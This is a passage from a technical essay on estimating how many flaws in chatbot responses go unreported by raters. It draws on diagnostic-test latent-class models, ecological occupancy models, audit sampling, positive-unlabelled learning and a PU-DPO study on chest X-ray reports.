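Estimating the rates from one pool of responses takes at least three raters. Two raters produce only three independent proportions (both complain, only the first complains, only the second complains), which is too few to estimate five rates. Three raters produce seven proportions for seven rates.

Hui and Walter (1980) showed in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* that two raters are enough if they judge two groups with different flaw rates and make errors at the same rates in both. Their judgments then provide six proportions from which to estimate six unknowns. Hui and Walter used results from two tuberculosis skin tests, the Mantoux and the Tine, which other researchers had given to 555 people in a school district and 1,322 in a sanatorium. Without knowing who was ill, they estimated that 2.7%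 of the first group and 71.7% of the second had tuberculosis, and that the Mantoux missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine 3.1%. Among 362 patients whose disease had been confirmed by laboratory cultures, the Mantoux had missed 3.0% and the Tine 3.3%.

A developer could use this method with two raters who each judge the same coding and legal answers. *Diagnosing diagnostic tests* (2005) lists the method's assumptions. Each rater must be equally sensitive to flaws on both topics, which fails if they know more about code than about law. The raters' errors must also be independent of each other, both among flawed answers and among sound ones. Hui and Walter consider this reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. Their own example is less convincing, because both tests detect a skin reaction. Two raters with the same training and guidelines are also likely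 to make the same mistakes.

As with a complaint log, the equations fit equally well if you swap the labels "flawed" and "sound". Hui and Walter rule out the swapped solution by assuming that the standard test is better than chance.

If some raters make the same mistakes, the model can overestimate their accuracy because they agree. With two such raters and one independent rater, it tends to overestimate the accuracy of the pair and underestimate that of the third. Torrance (1994), in *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*, studied how these dependent errors affect estimates of disease rates and test accuracy.

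Some of the dependence comes from difficulty, because everyone does worse on hard items. GLAD, a later model, gives each rater an ability α and each item an ease β, and sets the chance of a correct judgement to 1/(1 + e^(−αβ)). A rater with α = 2 is right 88% of the time when β is 1 and 55% of the time when β is 0.1. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends GLAD when items vary in difficulty, but notes that it assumes symmetric errors, whereas Dawid and Skene's model doesn't. That is a serious limitation for complaints, because raters may miss half of all flaws and still rarely fault a sound response. GLAD also treats a competent rater as guessing, at 50%, on the hardest items, whereas people who can't see a flaw at all nearly always pass the response.

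### Absent or not seen

Ecologists face the same question when they visit a pond and hear no toads. MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues (2002), in *Estimating Site Occupancy Rates When Detection Probabilities Are Less Than One*, proposed visiting each site several times and using the pattern of detections to estimate how many sites the species occupies. If ψ is the probability that toads live at a pond and p is the probability of hearing them on one visit when they do, then the probability of hearing nothing on T visits is:

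ψ(1 − p)^T + (1 − ψ)

The first term covers ponds where toads were present but silent, and the second covers ponds without toads. For complaints, each pond corresponds to a response and each visit to a rater, while ψ is the flaw rate and p is the sensitivity.

MacKenzie and colleagues applied the model to volunteers' records from 29 wetland sites in Maryland, each visited about nine times on average. The volunteers had heard American toads at 34% of the sites, and the model estimated that toads lived at 49%, with a standard error of about 13 points. For spring peepers, a noisier frog, the model raised the figure only from 83% to 85%.

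Their simulations give a rough idea of how many raters a project needs. Five visits gave reasonable estimates if the chance of detecting the species on each visit was at least 0.3, while two visits were enough only if it was at least 0.5. When detection was rare, the model sometimes produced an estimate that the species lived almost everywhere, with a misleadingly small margin of error.

The model assumes that nobody reports a toad that isn't there, but a rater may complain about a sound response. If each of five raters complains about 2% of sound responses, almost 10% of sound responses draw at least one complaint, and the model counts all of them as flawed. *Improving occupancy estimation when two types of observational error occur* (Miller et al., 2011) extended the approach to allow for false detections.

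### Shared blind spots

None of these models can find a flaw that every rater misses. Suppose 20% of responses are flawed, each rater reports half of all flaws, and nobody complains falsely. If five raters miss flaws independently, the chance that all five miss a given flaw is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. A response with no complaints then has a 0.8% chance of being flawed.

Now suppose 30% of flaws lie in a shared blind spot. Each rater still reports half of all flaws, so they must report 71% of the flaws they can see. The table compares the two cases.

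| Raters who stayed silent | Chance of a flaw if misses are independent | Chance of a flaw if 30% of flaws lie in a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| 2 | 5.9% | 8.2% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 7.3% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 7.0% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 7.0% |

If one rater reports no flaw, the chance that the response has one is the same with or without a blind spot. If five raters report none, that chance is nine times as high with a blind spot, and adding more raters hardly lowers it further. A latent-class model won't reveal the blind spot either. Responses with blind-spot flaws get no complaints, like sound ones, so the model counts them as sound. It fits the data perfectly with an estimated flaw rate of 14% and a sensitivity of 71%.

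Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often AI judges are wrong together. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 sentence pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Their unanimous answers were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% under independence.

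Kohli summarises the overlap as an effective number of votes, k/(1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and φ = 0.391, this is about 2.2. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would count as only about 2.6 votes (1/0.391). Dawid and Skene's method didn't help. It got 70.7% of the pairs right, while a simple majority vote got 72.0%.

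People did better in the comparison. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are worth between four and six independent votes, depending on the dataset. But the comparison favours people, because Kohli treated the majority answer of 100 human annotators as correct. This method can't detect a blind spot that most people share, because it would count their mistake as the right answer.

### Planting flaws

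A developer can measure sensitivity directly by putting flaws into responses, mixing these responses into the raters' normal work and counting the complaints. If raters report 35 of 100 planted flaws, d is about 0.35, with a 95% interval of 26% to 45%. The developer can measure f by including responses that experts have carefully checked and found sound. With a complaint rate c for ordinary responses, the flaw rate is:

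π = (c − f)/(d − f)

A developer can plant known flaws in some answers and measure how often raters catch them. If raters catch 35% of flaws, wrongly complain about 2% of sound answers, and complain about 8% of answers overall, then about 18% of answers are flawed, because (0.08 − 0.02) / (0.35 − 0.02) ≈ 0.18. The advantage over adding raters is that the developer knows where the planted flaws are, and so can find blind spots that all the raters share. For example, if every rater passes 50 answers with invented sources, the developer learns that the raters are missing that kind of flaw.

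The calculation works only if raters find planted flaws about as often as natural ones, but planted flaws may be easier to find. If a developer changes one date in a sound answer, the new date may clash with the rest of the text, whereas a model that gets a date wrong may make the rest of its answer fit the mistake. Raters may also find a larger share of the flaws than they normally would if the batch contains many more flaws than usual, or if they notice that they are being tested.

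Planted flaws can also be harder to find than real ones, because people who design a test often leave out the obvious ones, while a real model may produce plenty of garbled or unfinished answers. *Evaluation of capture-recapture models* calls for testing an estimation method on naturally occurring defects before relying on it in real projects, which seems sensible here too.

A developer can get more natural flaws by reusing real responses in which experts have already found a problem. Raters then see mistakes the model has made, although the set leaves out any the experts missed. The developer should keep these responses as rare as real flaws seem to be, and measure each important kind of flaw separately.

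An expert should also confirm that each planted flaw makes the response worse. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) looked for wrong labels in tests for reward models and other AI judges. Some of these tests create the worse response by injecting an error, which is supposed to guarantee that the label is right. But one test sometimes paired a very short "good" answer with a detailed answer that contained a small injected error. The detailed answer could still be better, so a rater who prefers it may not be making a mistake.

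Planted flaws cover only the kinds that somebody thought to plant, and they don't show how often the model produces each kind. Finding that out requires looking at ordinary responses.

### Auditing a random sample of silent responses

Many organisations check complaints but never check the items that drew no complaint. Similarly, Walter points out in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity When Disease Confirmation Is Limited* that medical researchers usually confirm a diagnosis only in people with at least one positive test result. Checking complaints shows how many are valid, but not how many flaws went unreported.

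Suppose raters judge 1,000 responses and make 50 complaints, all valid and each about a different response. An expert checks a random 200 of the 950 responses without complaints and finds that 14 are flawed. This suggests that about 7% of the 950, or roughly 66, are flawed. Raters therefore reported 50 of about 116 flawed responses, so d is about 43% and the flaw rate is about 12%.

The 95% interval for the 7% runs from 4.2% to 11.4%, so the silent responses contain between 40 and 108 flawed ones, and d lies between 32% and 56%. That range for d is wide, but much narrower than the complaint log alone allows. It assumes only that the expert chooses the responses at random and judges them correctly. It holds regardless of why raters stayed silent, even if they don't miss flaws independently or at the same rate.

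The right sample size depends on how rare the flaw is. To measure a share p to within a margin e with 95% confidence, a developer needs about 1.96² × p(1 − p)/e² responses. With p = 0.5 and e = 0.05, this gives 385, the number of items that *IncompeBench* (2026) had people review in an audit of AI labels for music searches. A margin of five percentage points is too wide for a flaw that occurs in 1% of silent responses, and a margin of half a point would take about 1,500 responses. If an audit of n responses finds no flaws, the true rate is probably below 3/n, so it could still be as high as 1.5% after 200 clean responses.

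### Spending a fixed audit budget

A developer who can pay for only 200 checks can learn more from them by first sorting the silent responses by risk. Land and Bikel's work suggests how much this could help. They looked for test items that stronger models answered "wrongly" more often than weaker ones did, a sign that the answer key is wrong. Of the items they flagged, 81% were mislabelled or had no clear answer, compared with 3% of the others. An AI system made these judgements, so the percentages are approximate.

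Suppose a similar method flags 500 of 10,000 silent responses, and 81% of the flagged responses and 3% of the rest are flawed. There are then 405 flawed responses in the flagged group and 285 in the other. If the developer can check 200 responses and wants to fix as many as possible, they should check only flagged ones, and will find about 162 flawed responses. But they will learn nothing about the 285 flawed responses in the unflagged group.

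To measure the flaw rate, the developer should sample flagged and unflagged responses in proportion to each group's size multiplied by √(p(1 − p)), where p is the group's flaw rate. In a sample of 200, this means about 22 flagged responses and 178 unflagged ones. The developer then weights the two measured flaw rates by the groups' shares of all responses, 5% and 95%. The standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for a simple random sample of 200, which would have to be almost twice as large to be as precise. The developer won't know the two flaw rates in advance but can estimate them roughly with a small pilot audit.

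Anyone who sorts responses this way has to apply the weights when estimating how many silent responses are flawed. Without them, the sample above would give an estimate of about 12%, when the true figure is 6.9%.

### When the auditor makes mistakes

An expert auditor will miss some flaws too. If the expert in the earlier example catches 80% of the flaws in silent responses, the estimated share of those responses that are flawed rises from 7% to 7/0.8 = 8.75%, and the raters' estimated sensitivity falls from 43% to 38%. False alarms have the opposite effect and can matter more when flaws are rare. If the expert also faults 3% of sound responses, nearly 6 of the 14 flaws found are probably false alarms, and the estimated share of silent responses that are flawed drops to 5.2%.

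Walter and Irwig warn against assuming that a senior clinician always makes the right diagnosis, because this distorts the estimated error rates of everyone compared with that clinician. According to Hui and Walter, researchers who ignore the standard test's false positives overestimate how many cases the new test misses. In the same way, an auditor who reports flaws that aren't there makes raters look less observant than they are.

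The auditor's skill is hard to measure because the flaws that matter are the ones raters didn't report. These are probably harder to spot than average, so an expert who recognises 95% of the flaws in complaints may recognise far fewer in responses that drew no complaint. The developer can ask a second expert to check part of the sample independently and use the overlap to estimate how many flaws both missed. That estimate will again be too low if both experts tend to miss the same flaws, so it helps to choose experts with different backgrounds or give them a tool that raters didn't have, such as a library database for checking citations.

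Auditors shouldn't know whether a response drew a complaint, because they may go easy on those that didn't. In *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (2026), people audited an AI agent's labels and used the agent's output as the starting point for deciding which labels were correct. By that standard, 95.9% of the agent's labels were right, but the study treats this as an upper limit, since people may have accepted labels they wouldn't have chosen themselves. The agent also missed 16% of the labels that the audited records should have had.

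### AI systems as auditors

An AI system can check every response that drew no complaint for much less than an expert would charge to check a sample. For example, *amc* (2025), which presents a system that classifies astronomy papers by the telescope they used, suggests having language models recheck the papers that human classifiers rejected, to find any they missed.

Recent studies suggest that AI systems can find many human errors. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) re-examined cases where a model disagreed with human annotators. The annotators were wrong in 10 of 35 disagreements with OpenAI's o3-mini and 13 of 31 with its GPT-4o. *Auto-Features* (2026) had a language model repeat 5,440 judgements by 44 annotators about features in car adverts. Two annotators agreed very poorly with the model, and manual review confirmed that both had misunderstood the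 task. But they had made only 30 of the judgements, so replacing their work barely changed the overall agreement.

False alarms are a common problem. *LLMs as Span Annotators* found that models flagged harmless details such as rounded numbers. In *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026), a panel of AI judges checked 500 English translations of passages in Pali, an ancient Indian language. A human expert had found errors in 190 of them, and the panel caught 97.4% of these. It also flagged about a third of the 310 translations the expert considered valid, so 64.5% of its flags were right.

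That figure would be much lower if few of the silent responses were flawed. If 70 of 1,000 silent responses are flawed and the panel performs equally well, it flags 68 of those and about 306 sound ones, so only 18% of its flags are correct. An expert would still save a lot of work by checking 374 responses instead of 1,000. But a developer who counted every flag as a flaw would estimate the flaw rate among silent responses at 37% instead of 7%.

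It therefore makes sense to let the AI system choose what people check and let people make the decision. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, did this for a test of medical calculations whose answers came partly from older AI models. New AI agents recalculated the answers without seeing the originals, and physicians worked out 50 of the most disputed cases without seeing either answer. The physicians agreed with the new answers 74% of the time and with the originals 20% of the time. The 20% doesn't apply to the whole test, because these cases were chosen for their large disagreements. The researchers estimate that at least 27% of all the test's answers are wrong or impossible to calculate.

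Labels can also change because the guidelines changed, so a developer who counted every changed label as a missed flaw would be measuring the effect of the new guidelines as well as the first raters' mistakes. In *WhoSaidIt*, Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) used a language model to help rewrite the guidelines for labelling what a sentence reveals about its speaker, then had people relabel a sample with many disagreements. For the speaker's gender, the old and new labels agreed almost perfectly in Japanese and Italian and hardly at all in English and Chinese. Gao and colleagues attribute this to differences in how annotators infer gender.

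The hardest errors to find are those that the AI system and the raters share. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* acknowledges that nobody checked the cases where the model and the annotators agreed. There could be many errors among such cases. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, reviewed all 400,000 scanned documents in that dataset and found that about 10.5% had the wrong label, including 31.3% of those labelled as letters. The best published model, trained on these labels, disagrees with only 1.2% of the labels in the test set. If the test labels are wrong as often as the rest, an audit that checked only disagreements would miss at least 88% of the wrong ones.

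Models trained on human judgements of chatbot answers could plausibly learn to overlook invented sources in the same way. A developer who uses an AI auditor should therefore have an expert check a random sample of the responses that neither the raters nor the auditor faulted. If the expert finds no flaws in 300 of them, the flaw rate in that group is probably below 1%, at least for flaws the expert can recognise.

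## Weighting silent items when every flaw is equally likely to be reported

An audit can show how many silent responses are flawed, but training needs a label for every one, including the thousands nobody audited. Positive-unlabelled (PU) learning can supply those labels if raters report every flaw with the same probability d (the SCAR assumption). The developer can either give each silent response its own weight or correct the total training loss for unreported flaws.

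### Counting each silent response twice

Elkan and Noto start by training a classifier to predict complaints. Write g for the complaint probability it predicts for responses with certain features. Under SCAR, and with no false complaints, such responses are flawed with probability g/d. Putting g/d in place of the flaw rate in the formula for silence gives:

P(flaw given silence) = (g/d)(1 − d)/(1 − g) = [(1 − d)/d] × [g/(1 − g)]

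Suppose d is 0.4 and raters complain about 20 of 100 legal answers, so g is 0.2. Those 20 are 40% of the flawed answers, so 50 answers are flawed, and 30 of those drew no complaint. The flawed share of the 80 silent answers is therefore 30/80 = 0.375, which matches the formula's 1.5 × 0.25. Each silent answer enters the training data twice, as flawed with weight 0.375 and as sound with weight 0.625. An answer that drew a complaint enters once, as flawed, with weight 1.

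The flawed weights add up to 20 + 80 × 0.375 = 50, the true number of flawed answers. If the developer counted silence as approval, the weights would add up to 20, and a reward model would learn that a fifth of such answers are flawed when half of them are. The developer can't tell from the weights which 30 silent answers are flawed, because answers with the same features get the same weight.

The weights are accurate only if d and g are. In the example, d is 0.4 and the weight is 0.375, but the weight would be 0.06 if d were 0.8 and 1 if d were 0.2. Elkan and Noto also warn that g has to be a correct probability, which many classifiers produce only after an extra step that adjusts their scores to match observed frequencies. If the classifier predicts 0.3 for answers that draw complaints 20% of the time, the weight rises from 0.375 to 0.64.

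Elkan and Noto tested the weights on a search for protein records that belonged in a specialised database. They had 2,453 records from that database and 4,906 from a general one, and had already found by hand that 348 of the general records also belonged. They scored each method by F1, which falls when a classifier misses relevant records or retrieves irrelevant ones. A classifier trained with the weights scored 0.942, close to the 0.947 of one trained on the true labels. The best earlier method scored 0.928 and took 621 training runs instead of two.

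This test was easy compared with complaint data, because 88% of the relevant records already had labels. The factor (1 − d)/d was therefore only 0.14. When raters report a tenth of all flaws, the factor is 9, so a small error in a low g changes the weight much more.

False complaints require another correction. If sound responses draw complaints at rate f, the flaw probability for responses with complaint rate g is (g − f)/(d − f) instead of g/d, and a complaint no longer warrants full weight. With d = 0.4 and f = 0.02, about 95% of complaints are valid among responses that draw complaints 20% of the time, but only about 35% are valid among those that draw complaints 3% of the time. A developer who gives every complaint a weight of 1 will train the reward model to score responses too low on the topics where the chatbot does best.

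### Correcting the total loss

A developer can also leave individual responses unweighted and estimate what a model's total error would be if all the labels were correct. A classifier that sorts responses into flawed and sound can mistake a flawed response for a sound one, or a sound response for a flawed one. The responses that drew complaints are enough to measure how often it mistakes flawed responses for sound ones, because under SCAR they are a random sample of the flawed responses.

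There is no similar sample of sound responses. But the developer can count how many of all responses the classifier calls flawed, and subtract the ones that really are:

error = π × (share of complaints called sound) + [share of all responses called flawed − π × (share of complaints called flawed)]

Here, the number of complaints means the number of responses that received at least one. Suppose 200 of 1,000 responses are flawed and raters complain about 80 of them. The classifier labels 24 of those 80 (30%) as sound, and labels 220 of all 1,000 responses as flawed. The estimated error rate is 0.2 × 0.3 + (0.22 − 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.06 + 0.08 = 14%, where the first term is missed flaws and the second is sound responses labeled as flawed.

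If the developer counted silence as approval, the error would seem to be 18.8%. All 164 silent responses that the classifier called flawed would count as mistakes, although about 84 of them did have flaws that raters had missed. Training on the uncorrected error therefore teaches a model to stop finding such flaws.

Training needs a smooth loss instead of a count of mistakes. Write L(group, label) for the average loss if every response in the group had that label. The formula becomes:

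R = π·L(complaints, flawed) + L(all, sound) − π·L(complaints, sound)

This is the unbiased risk estimator, which du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama developed in 2014 and 2015. "Unbiased" means that, for any fixed model, its average over many random samples equals the loss with correct labels. The group "all" has to include the responses that drew complaints. A developer who leaves them out has to replace π with the share of silent responses that are flawed, which is lower.

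### Why the estimate can go negative

The estimator fails with models that can memorise their training data. Suppose a neural network learns to recognise the 80 responses that drew complaints and labels everything else sound. It labels none of the 80 sound, so the first term is zero. It labels 8% of all responses flawed, so the estimated error is 0 + 0.08 − 0.2 × 1 = −12%. A real error rate can't be negative, and this network would miss every flaw in new responses. Yet training would select it over the classifier that hasn't memorised the data, which has an error of 14%.

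In *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017) showed this happening with a network that learned to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, using 100 labelled even digits and 59,900 unlabelled digits. The estimated loss on the training data kept falling and went below zero, while the loss on new digits fell at first and then rose.

The part of the formula that goes wrong is L(all, sound) − π·L(complaints, sound). It estimates the loss on sound responses, which can't be negative, so Kiryo and colleagues replace it with zero whenever it falls below zero:

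R = π·L(complaints, flawed) + max{0, L(all, sound) − π·L(complaints, sound)}

In the example, the memorising network's error is now 0% instead of −12%. That is still lower than the honest classifier's 14%, so the limit alone doesn't make the honest classifier look better. Kiryo and colleagues' training algorithm therefore also adjusts the network when the term falls below zero on a small batch of data. It changes the network in the direction that raises the term, which partly undoes the memorising.

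With 1,000 labelled positives, the non-negative version fixed the overfitting on all four datasets tested. On three of them it also beat an ordinary classifier trained on the same positives and a limited number of labelled negatives. The non-negative version biases the estimated loss slightly upward, but this bias shrinks quickly as the data grow.

Kiryo and colleagues say that simple linear models usually don't need this repair, but reward models are large neural networks, so they probably need it. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) still builds on the non-negative version and adapts it to positives that are rare and hard to separate from negatives, as flaws in a good chatbot's answers tend to be.

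### Estimating the flaw rate

Both versions of the loss require π. The best way to estimate it is to audit silent responses, but PU researchers have also tried to estimate it from the labelled and unlabelled items alone. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021) do this in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* by looking at the items most likely to be positive.

To apply Best Bin Estimation to complaints, a developer would train a classifier to separate responses that drew complaints from silent ones, then use it to score responses it was not trained on. Suppose 30% of the responses with complaints score above some threshold, and 4.5% of the silent ones do. If no sound response scores that high, every silent response above the threshold is flawed. Under SCAR, 30% of the flawed silent responses should score that high too, so 4.5/30 = 15% of all silent responses are flawed.

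The estimate is too high if some sound responses also pass the threshold. If 1% of them do, 5.35% of all silent responses pass and the estimate rises to about 18%. A higher threshold lets in fewer sound responses but leaves fewer responses to count, which makes the estimate less reliable. Garg and colleagues balance the two problems by choosing the threshold that gives the lowest upper confidence limit.

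Their method needs only some flaws to be unmistakable, and garbled answers might be enough. Elkan and Noto's way of estimating d requires that flawed and sound responses never look alike. But their method relies heavily on SCAR, the assumption that every flaw is equally likely to be reported, and raters seem most likely to report the unmistakable ones.

Suppose 50 of 200 flaws in 1,000 responses are obvious, and raters report 80% of the obvious flaws and 20% of the others. They file 40 + 30 = 70 complaints. If only the obvious flaws pass the threshold, 57% of complaints pass, as do 10 of the 930 silent responses (1.1%). The method then estimates that 1.9% of silent responses are flawed, when 14% actually are.

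The result is the flaw rate among silent responses, so the developer has to add the complaints back to get π. If 8% of responses draw complaints and 13% of the rest have unreported flaws, π is 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.13 ≈ 20%.

Garg and colleagues also train a classifier without the subtraction in the loss formula. If they estimate that 15% of the unlabelled items are positive, they leave out the 15% that the current classifier rates most likely to be positive, train on the rest as negatives, and repeat. They alternate this training with new estimates of the share of positives, and the combined method outperforms earlier ones, including the non-negative version, on a range of image and text data.

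### What happens when the flaw rate is wrong

The table shows how a wrong π affects the corrected loss for the classifier with a true error of 14%, using the same formula with three values of π.

| π used in the formula | Flaws missed | Sound responses called flawed | Estimated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 (the complaint rate) | 2.4% | 16.4% | 18.8% |
| 0.20 (correct) | 6.0% | 8.0% | 14.0% |
| 0.30 | 9.0% | 1.0% | 10.0% |

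Setting π equal to the complaint rate gives 18.8%, the same result as counting silence as approval. The two always match, because setting π this way assumes that raters reported every flaw. A π that is too low therefore makes a model less likely to flag flaws. A π that is too high penalizes false alarms too lightly, so the model finds more real flaws but also faults more sound responses.

Kiryo and colleagues trained networks with values of π from 20% below the true one to 20% above it. On handwritten digits, the correct value worked best, and guessing too low hurt more than guessing too high. On the other three datasets, a value 10% or 20% too high worked at least as well as the correct one. Kiryo and colleagues suggest that a high π helps because it keeps the training further from the version that overfits. If so, the advantage comes from how neural networks train and doesn't show that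 overestimating flaws is harmless.

### Findings left out of chest X-ray reports

Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) combined these ideas with direct preference optimisation (DPO) in *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*. Models that generate reports from chest X-rays usually learn from radiologists' past reports, and radiologists don't always mention everything an image shows.

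To find out how much the reports leave out, the researchers had radiologists review 332 images from CheXpert, a public collection, and kept only the answers of the two who reviewed more than a handful. They counted a finding as present if either radiologist judged it probably or definitely present.

| Finding | Cases the original reports left out | Unmentioned findings that were there after all |
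|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) | 16 of 142 (11.3%) | 16 of 81 images (19.8%) |
| Atelectasis (partly collapsed lung) | 21 of 55 (38.2%) | 21 of 213 images (9.9%) |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 14 of 32 (43.8%) | 14 of 195 images (7.2%) |

If a mention corresponds to a complaint, the middle column is 1 − d and the last column is the chance of a flaw given silence. The original reports missed a smaller share of effusions than of any other finding, yet effusion was the finding most likely to be present when a report didn't mention it. Effusion was much more common in this sample, which the researchers had balanced by whether the original reports recorded it.

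These rates are rough estimates. With only 32 cases of cardiomegaly, the 95% interval for the share omitted runs from about 28% to 61%. A finding was also counted when just one radiologist saw it, so some of the apparent omissions may be false alarms by that radiologist.

### Edited pairs and a corrected DPO loss

DPO needs pairs of responses, so Kobayashi and colleagues made pairs that differ in one finding. They took a report the model had written and had a separate language model correct it against the radiologist's report. That second model then produced two versions, one that mentioned, say, a small left-sided effusion and one that didn't. Everything else was supposed to stay the same. A radiologist checked 70 pairs and, of the 69 that had an answer, judged 67 usable.

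If the original report mentions the effusion, the version that mentions it is better. If the original report doesn't mention it, ordinary DPO would treat the version without it as better, but the corrected method (PU-DPO) treats the pair as unlabelled.

Write s for the probability that the model prefers the version with the finding. DPO calculates this by comparing how much training has raised the probability of each version relative to the starting model:

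s = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z = β × (change in log-probability of the version with the finding − change for the version without it)

Here β is a constant that the researchers choose. The loss is −log s when the finding is present and −log(1 − s) when it is absent. Putting these into the non-negative formula gives:

R = π·mean(−log s over reported cases) + max{0, mean(−log(1 − s) over all cases) − π·mean(−log(1 − s) over reported cases)}

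Kobayashi and colleagues use a batch of 64 images to show how the correction works. The finding is present in 60% of them, or 38.4 on average, and the original reports mention it in 32. When the finding is present, the model gives the version that mentions it a probability of 0.9. With correct labels, the images that show the finding would push the model towards mentioning it with a strength of 0.06. The hidden cases, where the finding is present but unreported, push the model towards leaving it out with a strength of 0.09. Under PU-DPO, the reported cases push towards mentioning it with a strength of 0.15, so the net push is 0.06, the same as with correct labels.

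Under ordinary DPO, the reported cases have a weight of only 0.05 when averaged over the same batch. The hidden cases outweigh them, so training on the images that show the finding makes the model more likely, on balance, to omit it. PU-DPO does not identify the hidden cases. It uses the reported cases to cancel their effect, which works only if the two groups are alike on average.

### How well the correction worked

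For a controlled test, the researchers took equal numbers of images in which the finding was definitely present and definitely absent. They removed the mention of the finding from 10%, 20% or 30% of the positive reports at random, so SCAR held by design. They gave PU-DPO the true π of 0.5. The table shows the trained models' sensitivity, which is the share of present findings they mentioned.

| Mentions removed | Effusion, ordinary DPO | Effusion, PU-DPO | Cardiomegaly, ordinary DPO | Cardiomegaly, PU-DPO |
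|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.78 |

For effusion, PU-DPO stayed between 0.76 and 0.77. Ordinary DPO declined, though it did better with 30% of mentions removed than with 20%. The researchers ran each setting once, so some of these differences may be chance. PU-DPO found more cases of cardiomegaly, but with 30% of mentions removed, it correctly left out the finding in 87% of the images without it, compared with 91% for ordinary DPO.

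Dr-DPO, a version of DPO designed for noisy preference labels in general, did no better than ordinary DPO at the highest noise level. Its sensitivity for effusion fell to 0.63. Dr-DPO reduces the influence of pairs that the model rates as unlikely, but a model that hasn't learned to detect subtle effusions won't rate a report as unlikely for omitting one.

The real reports were a harder test because the researchers had to estimate π, mostly with Garg and colleagues' method. They trained three models on seven narrow kinds of finding, such as a small effusion on the left. PU-DPO had a higher F1 than ordinary DPO in 17 of 18 comparisons and tied in the other, with gains of up to 0.05. But these comparisons used only findings that the original reports had confirmed or ruled out, so they don't test whether the models learned to find what the reports left out.

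On a smaller set of 500 images that five radiologists had labelled, PU-DPO recovered more of the unmentioned cases of atelectasis than ordinary DPO did, but it didn't help with cardiomegaly. The researchers caution that the set is too small to establish consistent improvements.

### Where SCAR failed

Kobayashi and colleagues tested SCAR directly on the 500 images. If radiologists leave out findings at random, images with a reported finding should look like images where the same finding is present but unreported. They used a neural network to convert each image into a list of numbers, then tested whether the two groups differed. They found a difference for cardiomegaly (p = 0.016) but not for atelectasis (p = 0.98) or effusion (p = 0.94).

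This fits the results well. The correction worked for cardiomegaly in the controlled test, where the researchers removed mentions at random, but it didn't work with real omissions, which were not random. The tests also differed in other ways, such as how the researchers chose π, so SCAR may not be the whole explanation.

The test is better at detecting a violation of SCAR than at ruling one out. It compared 80 reported effusions with only 20 unreported ones, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. A developer could run the same test on a chatbot's answers by comparing the flaws that raters reported with those an auditor found in silent responses. The audit would need to find a few hundred hidden flaws before a result of "no difference" was much evidence for SCAR.

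The researchers call a conservative underestimate of π the safe strategy, but in an appendix they recommend erring slightly high. In the controlled test with 20% of effusion mentions removed, a π of 0.6 raised sensitivity to 0.81, while a π of 0.4 gave 0.69, the same as ordinary DPO. The last two results match because setting π to 0.4 amounts to assuming that no mentions are missing. Effusion was present in half of the images, and the reports still mentioned it in 80% of those, which is 40% of all images.

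So a low π is safe only in that it avoids extra false alarms, and it gives up the benefit of the correction. Erring high makes more sense for a flaw such as dangerous medical advice, where a miss is much worse than a false alarm. If the complaints are valid, π should never be lower than the complaint rate, because the loss would then treat some reported flaws as sound.

### From radiologists to raters

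Here the X-ray corresponds to the chatbot's response, and the radiologist's report to the rater's list of flaws. PU-DPO trains a model to write the report, so its closest equivalent is training an AI critic to list flaws. The developer would generate two critiques of the same response, one that mentions an invented source and one that doesn't. If the rater complained about the source, the critique that mentions it is better, and if the rater was silent, the pair is unlabelled. The developer can train a reward model on responses with the non-negative loss, so it doesn't need edited pairs.

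The reasons for silence may be quite different, though. A radiologist may see an enlarged heart and leave it out because the doctor only asked whether a tube was in the right place. Kobayashi and colleagues attribute the omissions to this kind of prioritising as well as to subtle findings. Radiologists may therefore have a high noticing rate but a low reporting rate. A hospital can also record the purpose of a scan, so an analyst could in principle allow for it.

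Raters who overlook flaws fit SCAR's assumption that every flaw is equally likely to be reported less well, because the flaws they overlook are probably harder to see than the ones they report. A reward model trained on the reported flaws will then learn to recognize obvious flaws, and the correction will treat the overlooked ones as if they were similar. No weighting can recover a kind of flaw that raters never report.

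The methods in this section therefore work best for flaws that raters can see easily but don't always bother to report, such as an answer in the wrong language. Even then, people may report serious cases more often than trivial ones. Kobayashi and colleagues try to limit this problem by dividing findings into narrow kinds and assuming SCAR only within each kind, with a separate π for each. A developer could do the same with flaws, but would need enough complaints about every kind to estimate its rates.

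## Weighting silent items when some flaws are more likely to be reported

Dividing flaws into ever narrower kinds soon leaves too few complaints about each. A developer can instead estimate each response's propensity, the chance that raters would report it if it were flawed, and give more weight to complaints about flaws that raters seldom report. This works well if the developer has measured the propensities by auditing responses or planting flaws. Some newer methods try to learn them from the feedback log alone, which is much harder.

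### How many flaws one complaint represents

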